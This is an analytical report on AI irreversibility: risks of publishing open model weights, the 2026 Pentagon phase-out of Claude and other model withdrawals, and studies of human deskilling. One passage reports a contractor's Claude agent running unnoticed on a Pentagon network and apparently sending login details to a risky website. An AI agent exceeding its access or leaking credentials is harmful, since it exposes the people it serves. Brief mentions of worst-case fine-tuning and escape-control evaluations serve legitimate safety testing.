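The estimate assumes that Moonshot would have published the same model on the same day whatever DeepSeek did. It might not have, since developers learn from and compete with one another's releases. A small chance of a long wait also raises the average considerably. Suppose there is a 90% chance that another company publishes an equivalent model in two months, and a 10% chance that nobody does for three years. Publication then brings access forward by an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 36 = 5.4 months, two-thirds of which comes from the unlikely case.

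The importance of the interval depends on what defenders would do with it. Two months might be long enough to repair many software flaws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that AI could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years to prepare even in the best case. Two months would make little difference to that preparation, but a pandemic that began during them would be just as irreversible even if another model was about to appear.

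### Marginal risk and its limit

Developers usually justify releasing model weights by arguing that the marginal risk is low, meaning that the release adds little to the harm people could already do without it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, 2025). They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The modified version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had not rated as highly dangerous in either field. It was slightly better than existing open models at some biological tasks but did not substantially advance what open models could do.

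Thinking Machines used similar reasoning for Inkling and its smaller version. Its staff tested the models for knowledge of weapons and hacking, for compliance with harmful requests, and for their handling of text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling for general misuse, dangerous technical help and attempts to escape human control, and examined how it handled conversations with vulnerable users. The company also ran a study like OpenAI's, training the models to bring out their most harmful abilities. It concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

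A marginal comparison is reasonable for a single decision, but every release raises the baseline. Epoch AI's scores for four open-weight models show how this can happen.

| Model | Date | Score | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

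Each gain is smaller than the margin of error, so each developer could have said that its model was about as capable as the last. Yet the total gain over nine months was 5.8 points, and Epoch AI equates 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Risk could accumulate in the same way, through releases that cannot be undone. If each release raised the expected harm by 5%, fifteen releases would roughly double it, even if no single decision to release had looked dangerous.

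A fixed baseline would prevent this. A developer could compare its model with the open models available on some past date, or set an absolute limit on how much any open model may help an attacker. The limit would be hard to choose and would do little if a company's rivals ignored it, which is why some people want governments to set it. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges part of the difficulty by calling a finding of no added danger "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use, since a model can increase harm without being more capable.

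### Closed models leak too

A company that keeps model weights on its own servers can still lose control of them, since a thief needs to copy them only once. In January 2024, a compressed version of an unpublished model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it. Mistral could not recall the model, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA. Even if a thief agreed to delete a copy, nobody could verify that it was the last one.

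Published weights are available to everyone, including defenders, who at least know that the model is in circulation. A government that stole weights could use them in secret, and the developer might not find out for months. Theft by one government might therefore lead to less harm from ordinary criminals than publication would, but more harm in a war.

Developers can also reproduce some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, which they trained from the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca followed instructions far better than the original LLaMA. The developer of a closed model can ban accounts used for distillation, but it can't take back the outputs they have already collected.

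Distillation became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to train its new Kimi K3. Amodei thinks industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese companies within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. If he is right, a developer may not control whether its frontier model's abilities are published, because someone else can distil some of them into another model and release it.

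Critics found the complaint hard to accept from an industry that has itself faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out. Distillation is also a routine method, so a rule against it would have to distinguish theft from ordinary use. Thinking Machines, for example, used something close to distillation when it trained Inkling on data from open models.

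### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines Lab proposes moving to open weights in stages. A developer would first give a small group access to a hosted model, then open monitored access to the public, and perhaps publish the weights later. Before then, it could let customers train the model while the weights stay on its servers. This carries more risk than letting them only ask the model questions, but the developer can still monitor what they do and revoke access. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers of access instead of a single choice between open and closed.

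The stages postpone the irreversible step until the developer has learned more, and they give defenders a head start. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their systems. Under the Thinking Machines plan, publication doesn't automatically follow the earlier stages. A developer might hold back a model for years, then release it when defences have improved.

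Learning this way has two problems. First, people who plan serious misuse have a reason to wait until nobody is watching, so the absence of serious misuse during monitored access is only weak evidence about what will happen once monitoring ends. Second, the company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready. It lists both as open questions and has promised a more detailed framework.

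In August 2026, Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Two weeks is short compared with the four to seven months that AISI thinks defenders usually have.

About two months after publication, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers post fixes in its public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer do anything about this, but Firefox's developers could shorten the time between posting a fix and delivering it. Most of the remedies that remain after a release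 similarly depend on people other than the model's developer.

### The dispute of 2026

The argument over open-weight models began when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers. On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 organisations backing the letter. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

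The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They oppose a ban because defenders need models as good as the attackers', and because relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also want customers to be able to leave a supplier. A business or government with its own copy can run it privately, adapt it and keep using it whatever happens to the developer. Users therefore value publication partly because it can't be recalled, although this also makes it dangerous. AISI similarly lists, among the benefits of openness, a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. Anthropic's customers lacked that protection in June, when two models became unavailable without warning.

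Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, to crack down on large-scale distillation and to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. His main disagreement with the letter's signatories is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. They expect it to, while he thinks the opposite is at least as likely and would decide the question by testing each model before release.

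Nvidia and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in the position they hold. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warn that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show which side is right.

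There is some evidence that released weights help defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, claimed that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called that overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Whether defenders can keep up probably depends on the type of harm, since software makers can patch millions of machines overnight but no one can strengthen people's immune systems that quickly.

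American rules still had gaps. The White House's voluntary safety review covered certain closed models but reportedly left out open ones. An article in Tech Policy Press blamed this partly on the industry's campaign and argued that opposing a ban was no reason to exempt open models from risk rules. Dries Buytaert, who created the web software Drupal, is more permissive in *Responsibility follows control*. He considers irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, but would block one only if extraordinary evidence showed a serious danger that rules on products and their use could not prevent in time. This standard is hard to meet before release, when few people have used the model, and blocking is no longer possible afterward.

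Export controls on a model must also take effect before its weights are published. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control when they publish. A government can restrict a hosted model, as the June order showed, or the chips needed to train the next one. A US rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and the government abandoned it that May. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) concludes that export controls can provide more time but can't stop abilities from spreading through open weights.

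Most leading open models come from China, so its government faces this problem. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping used a July speech both to endorse open source and to call for AI to remain secure and controllable. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. By exempting this technology, China concedes that a state can't recall what its companies have published. It can still stop them from publishing more, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can do so.

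Foreign users would keep their existing copies of an open model whatever its supplier decided, but they would depend on the supplier for newer models and might not get any. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats the prospect of fewer open models as an issue of national independence in AI. The European think tank CFG warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically replaces one dependence with another.

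A Chinese halt would also raise the marginal risk of releases by developers elsewhere. An American company deciding whether to publish a model's weights could no longer assume that an equivalent Chinese model was two months away.

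## What happened when institutions had to stop using an AI model

When a developer or a government switches off a hosted model, the forced withdrawal directly tests how much its users depended on it. Observers can see which work stopped, how long the replacement took and what people could no longer do. The largest such test so far took place in 2026, when the US military had to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

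### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, soldiers and analysts used AI tools to help plan operations, target weapons and search large collections of data. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

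On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, "effective immediately", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave the military longer, allowing six months for Anthropic to hand over its services to another provider. The formal designation followed in early March, so the six months ended at the end of August or in early September, depending on whether they are counted from the announcement or the designation.

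The withdrawal was easier because Anthropic was willing to help and a competitor was ready to step in. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon and said he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat operations. A bankrupt or hostile supplier might have offered no transition. Scientific American reports that within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

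### What the military had to replace

The tools and workflows that people had built around Claude were harder to replace than the model itself. Swapping one language model for another can be as simple as sending the same request to a different server. But the military's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir made for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, used prompts and workflows that developers had written with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. One source in Air Force Times said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers could also lose agents they had made to sift through data.

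Many staff did not want to switch. One IT contractor said the Pentagon's career technologists hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor thought Claude was the best model available and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build new workflows, and those workflows would have made the eventual move larger.

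Others delayed because they expected the order to be reversed. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. This was reasonable for a single office, which would have paid twice if it had migrated and then moved back. But if every office does the same, most of the institution's work will still be undone at the deadline. A withdrawal that people believe is temporary therefore gives a poor estimate of how long a permanent one would take.

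For a while, staff did a few tasks without any AI. An official told Reuters that staff had gone back to querying some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The work was slower, but people could still do it.

Small firms seem to have moved faster. Within about a week of the ban, an investor whose fund backs defence start-ups said that ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were still replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). The companies could presumably keep using Claude for other work unless lawyers decided otherwise.

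### Seven months to the announced end

On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) also reports that the department was already trying to install other models. In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

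The Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, before the Pentagon's own deadline (TechNews, 2026, *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*). For unclassified work, the Pentagon's separate portal, GenAI.mil, already offered Google's Gemini. It added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT's approval came after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

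Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, does not report what this was a percentage of. It could have been users, systems or requests, and the figures for each might be very different, since the last few systems to move are often the most complicated.

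On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling removed one reason to wait before dropping Claude. *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026), in the Portuguese newspaper Observador, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had completely stopped using Claude. That report came 220 days after the original order. Later in October, Vincent reported that 17 former officials had asked the court to reconsider.

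An official announcement ending the use of an AI model covers only the use that officials know about. On 31 October, in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, Constantin (2026) relayed a WIRED report that a contractor's Claude agent had run inside a Pentagon network for two months and appeared to have sent login details to a risky website. If any of those two months came after the announced end, the removal was incomplete. Either way, an institution that wants to remove an AI system first has to find every copy, including those its contractors brought in.

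### The dispute over Maven

Michael also said that "all" of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But several of the BBC's sources said that the military had kept using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). These sources described Claude as deeply embedded in the military's main intelligence and data systems, where it helped analysts sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets.

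The summary does not mention Maven, but it describes the kind of work Maven does. Both accounts could still be true. The services moved at different speeds, and *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that the Marine Corps had ruled out using Claude in Maven by 20 March. Palantir might have made other models the default in the summer while Claude stayed available to some users. Or the Iran work might have been part of the remaining 10%, on a system outside Maven.

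If replacements were still in testing on 8 June, and "months ago" on 10 September means at least two months, Maven's move must have finished between early June and early July. That schedule is possible but tight, because the supplier had to rebuild parts of the platform. Each side also had reasons to slant its account. Michael was defending the order while a court considered it, and some of the BBC's sources may have opposed the order from the start. Server logs would show when the move finished, but they are not public.

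Claims about how much the change hurt are similarly uncertain. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Palantir had a strong interest in saying so, because it sells the platform. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. A former defence official told the BBC that removing something so deeply integrated would be painful.

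None of these statements includes a measurement, such as analysts' task times or error rates before and after the switch. One official did estimate needing only 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, for work that took four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not allow agents or connect to an inbox, and did not claim that its models were worse. The gap might have been the same with Claude on that portal.

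### Forecasts and outcomes

People made several predictions about the phase-out, and it is now possible to check them.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, 27 February | Handover within six months | Announced end after a little over seven |
| Stanley, 17 March | More than a month before the move begins in Iran operations | Claude in use there until early October, by the BBC's sources |
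| A contractor's chief executive, spring | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an existing one | All known use ended sooner |
| Michael, 10 September | Finished by the end of September | Announced on 5 October |

The long forecast came from Joe Saunders, the chief executive of RunSafe Security, who had helped the military adopt chatbots. He estimated how long it could take to certify a replacement system for classified or military networks. The Pentagon removed Claude in 40% to 60% of that time. This suggests that Saunders was too pessimistic, but his estimate covered only certification, not the whole phase-out. The Pentagon may have certified the new models faster than usual because senior officials wanted it done. It may also have met its target partly by giving up functions, as the staff who went back to Excel did, and so removed Claude before an equivalent replacement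 was ready.

Hegseth's limit was closer than Saunders's estimate to the time the removal took, unsurprisingly, because Hegseth could order people to meet it. A deadline set by someone with that power is partly a forecast, but it also affects how long the work takes. The overrun of about a month was small by the standards of government computing and did not stop the removal.

More important for estimating points of no return, the people closest to the work seem to have overestimated how stuck they were. They knew the reversal cost, C, in detail but knew less about W, the highest cost the institution's leaders would accept. Before February 2026, an observer could have counted Claude's users, workflows and contracts and concluded that the Pentagon could not stop using it within a year. That observer would have measured C but missed that a political dispute had just sharply raised W.

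A single case can't show that such estimates are usually too high. The Pentagon has more money and more power over its suppliers than almost any other customer, and a small hospital that received the same order might take longer than its staff expected.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it switched both off worldwide, with no transition period, to comply with the Commerce Department's licensing order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

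The episode is weak evidence about dependence. After three days of access, few customers could have retrained staff, rebuilt software or let an older system lapse. The order applied to only two models, so customers could go back to what they had used the week before, including older versions of Claude.

The same order would have a different effect if businesses had used the model for three years. It would be useful to compare customers who lost a model at different times after adopting it, to see how quickly reversal gets harder. The June shutdown provides only the first point on that curve, at nearly zero.

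It did, however, show the harm of losing a model without notice, which the Pentagon case does not. With six months' notice, an institution can run the old and new systems side by side and test the replacement before relying on it, but with no notice, even a customer with several possible suppliers loses whatever the model was doing at that moment. The disruption from Britain's removal of Huawei telecoms equipment also depended on the deadline.

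### The retirement of GPT-4o

People can rely on a model for reasons that have little to do with work, as OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o showed. The company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, some because they had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying customers. In January 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove the model again, and it did so on 13 February. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision.

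GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o by most measures of ability, so an engineer would have considered it a ready substitute on the first day. But users who valued GPT-4o's particular manner had no substitute. Whether a replacement is adequate depends on what people were using the system for, and a developer may not know this until it tries to take the system away.

The case also shows that a deployment a developer cannot reverse at one point can become reversible later. In August 2025 OpenAI apparently could not retire GPT-4o without consequences it was unwilling to accept. Six months later it could, after most users had moved to newer models by themselves. Waiting made retirement easier because OpenAI controlled the default option and could steer new users to other models. An institution that keeps building on the system it hopes to leave would instead find leaving harder the longer it waited.

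### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Few researchers have measured what people produce after losing access to AI. They had a chance to in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from the end of March until 28 April. Because the ban came suddenly and neighbouring countries had no such rule, economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere, before and after it began. This method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the ban's effect as how much more output fell in Italy than in the comparison countries.

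*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban using data on more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Search and network data showed more use of tools for getting around censorship, such as the anonymous browsing network Tor. The lost output was equal to about one working day in a ban that lasted about four weeks.

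The evidence of evasion suggests that many programmers regained access to ChatGPT, so the recovery may not mean that they learned to manage without it. The initial fall could reflect time spent getting around the block as well as the loss of the tool.

Later studies of the same ban reached different estimates. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky examined over 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues compared 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal, and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%, knowledge sharing by 9.6% and the acquisition of new skills by 8.4%.

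The 50% fall over two days and the 6.4% effect of access could both be correct, because the studies covered different people and measured different kinds of output. Together they suggest a sharp drop in output followed by a much smaller loss. But all three studies measure code that appears on GitHub, which leaves out most office work. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so programmers who had worked without it the previous autumn could easily do so again. They could also keep using other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, because the order applied only to ChatGPT.

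### A supplier or AI itself

Almost all of these withdrawals left users with another AI system. An institution that has to drop one supplier can move to another, with a burden S, or work without AI, with a burden N, and it will choose whichever burden is smaller. The Pentagon switched suppliers for most of its work, which suggests that officials expected N to be larger than S. But the phase-out would have looked the same whether N was twice S or a hundred times S. The return to Excel gives some indication of N for a few tasks, probably the ones for which it was smallest.

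In 2026 the US military came to depend less on one supplier but probably more on AI. On 22 September, two weeks before the announced end of Claude, an official said that more than 100,000 personnel used Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Once the military stops maintaining those systems, it can't fall back on them. Palantir has also become harder to leave, and its platform stays in place whichever model runs inside it.

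Michael said it had been a mistake to rely "solely" on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, and the Pentagon now uses several. Using several models lowers S, because no single company can withhold the service, but it does not lower N and may raise it. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. The chance of losing all three is 0.1%, so a manager might reasonably stop paying for a manual backup. But if there is also a 1% chance that something makes all three unavailable at once, such as a shared flaw or a legal ban, the real risk is more than ten times as high, and the institution no longer has a manual backup.

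If governments ever had to stop using advanced AI altogether, they could not replace a dangerous model from one company with a similar one from another, so the Pentagon's seven months would be a very poor guide to how long they would need. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by letting people keep existing models, but it assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous.

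### What a real test would involve

Institutions could estimate N before they need to know it by running exercises without AI. Many hospitals already rehearse for the loss of their electronic records. A comparable exercise would switch off every AI system in a unit, including those contractors and other suppliers use on its behalf, and block private accounts so that staff could not get around the restriction the way Italian programmers apparently did. Managers would decide beforehand what counted as a serious loss, because afterwards they could describe almost any result as acceptable.

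The length of an interruption matters because delays accumulate. Suppose an office receives 100 new cases a day, handles 100 a day with AI and 70 without it, and would cause serious harm if its backlog passed 600. Without AI, the backlog grows by 30 cases a day, reaching 150 at the end of a five-day exercise and 600 on day 20. Managers who asked only whether the office had survived the week would conclude that it could do without AI. If they recorded how fast the backlog grew, they could see that the office had less than three weeks to find a substitute.

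The number of exercises matters too. If 20 units each go a week without AI and none fails seriously, the true chance of serious failure could still be as high as 14% per unit, since at that rate all 20 would get through the week about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Choosing the units at random would also help, because units that volunteer are likely to be those that expect to cope.

Some parts of a permanent withdrawal are hard to imitate in an exercise. Staff who know that AI will return on Monday can postpone difficult work, and a struggling unit can borrow people from units that still have AI, which it couldn't do if every unit lost AI at once. An exercise in a live emergency room or military operation could also hurt people, so managers would have to use simulations there or keep the AI running in the background so that someone could restore it immediately.

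Repeating the exercise each year would reveal more than any single result. A unit that handles 70 cases a day without AI this year and 50 next year is getting harder to disconnect from AI, even if its performance with AI keeps improving. The first exercises will probably give the most reassuring results, because most staff will have learned the job before they had AI.

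## Whether people can recover skills they hand to AI

Even staff who learned a job before they had AI may get worse at it once AI does most of the work, which researchers call deskilling. In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Jaeho Kim and colleagues argue that people who rely heavily on AI are already losing skills and the ability to function independently. They also argue that whole countries could be vulnerable if an outage or a geopolitical conflict cut off their AI systems. They want AI safety researchers to deal with this before it becomes irreversible. The paper develops its argument through scenarios. Its term "AI lock-in" describes something closer to dependence, since people might relearn a lost skill.

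If people can regain a skill with a few months of practice, dependence on AI is harmful but reversible. To find out whether they can, researchers would have to test people's unaided work before they adopt AI, while they use it, and after they stop. The main studies each cover only part of this sequence.

### Doctors looking for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

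Four Polish clinics introduced such a tool in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so their doctors kept doing examinations both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

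Something other than deskilling may explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without AI, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

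*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without AI remained steady over three years and 4,712 examinations at a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the study covered one centre and that its team included developers of the AI system.

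Neither study tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did. At three Norwegian clinics, thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. These polyps are easier to record than adenomas, which have to be identified by a laboratory test.

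| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, appearing while doctors use AI for some of their work and fading once they stop. This would reconcile their results with the Polish ones. But they did not test the doctors' unaided work during the AI phase, so the Norwegian doctors' skills may have fallen and recovered, or never fallen.

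The study also can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a final detection rate from about 23% to 31%. The lower end would be a fall of 5 points, almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors may also never have relied on AI much, because it had not improved their results.

### Pilots and students

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, although only two ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the mental work that computers usually do. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, six failed to fly the correct heading after an abandoned landing,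 and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that flew by hand, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. But a 1971 experiment had found a similar pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills survived well, while their memory for procedures deteriorated. In the 2014 study, pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Mental skills may therefore last longer if people keep following what the automation is doing, though it is hard to stay attentive when a system seldom fails.

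Students who hand a skill to AI may never acquire it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practised with a chatbot like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books.

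The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% compared with books alone, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. But pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had used books, while the hint-giving version made almost no difference. This is evidence that pupils learned less, not that they forgot what they knew. A profession could lose a skill this way if newcomers never master it, even if no existing member gets worse. The newcomers might not notice, since Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

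### A model with a threshold

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model in which a small improvement in AI can make human skill collapse. H is people's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for mastery, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. K is the AI's ability, where 1 equals a human expert. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

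dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, and forget at a rate β as they delegate. Learning is quickest when they have some skill to build on but are not yet near mastery. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets complete beginners learn slowly. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and γ measures how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy one another, with a strength δ that multiplies D̄, the average level of delegation.

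These equations contain a feedback loop in which delegation reduces skill, which makes AI look better by comparison, which leads to more delegation. When K is below 1, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 time steps, with some randomness and occasional AI failures. Average skill at the end depended sharply on K.

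| AI ability (K) | Average human skill (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The researchers put the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls fastest as AI improves. Under other model settings, it ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

### Does the evidence support the threshold?

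Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law by those of human experts. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, gets 0.86, so by this measure AI crossed the threshold three years before the paper appeared. That date is uncertain, because a lower estimate of GPT-4's law exam result would put it at 0.83, below the threshold. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is well past the threshold at 0.96.

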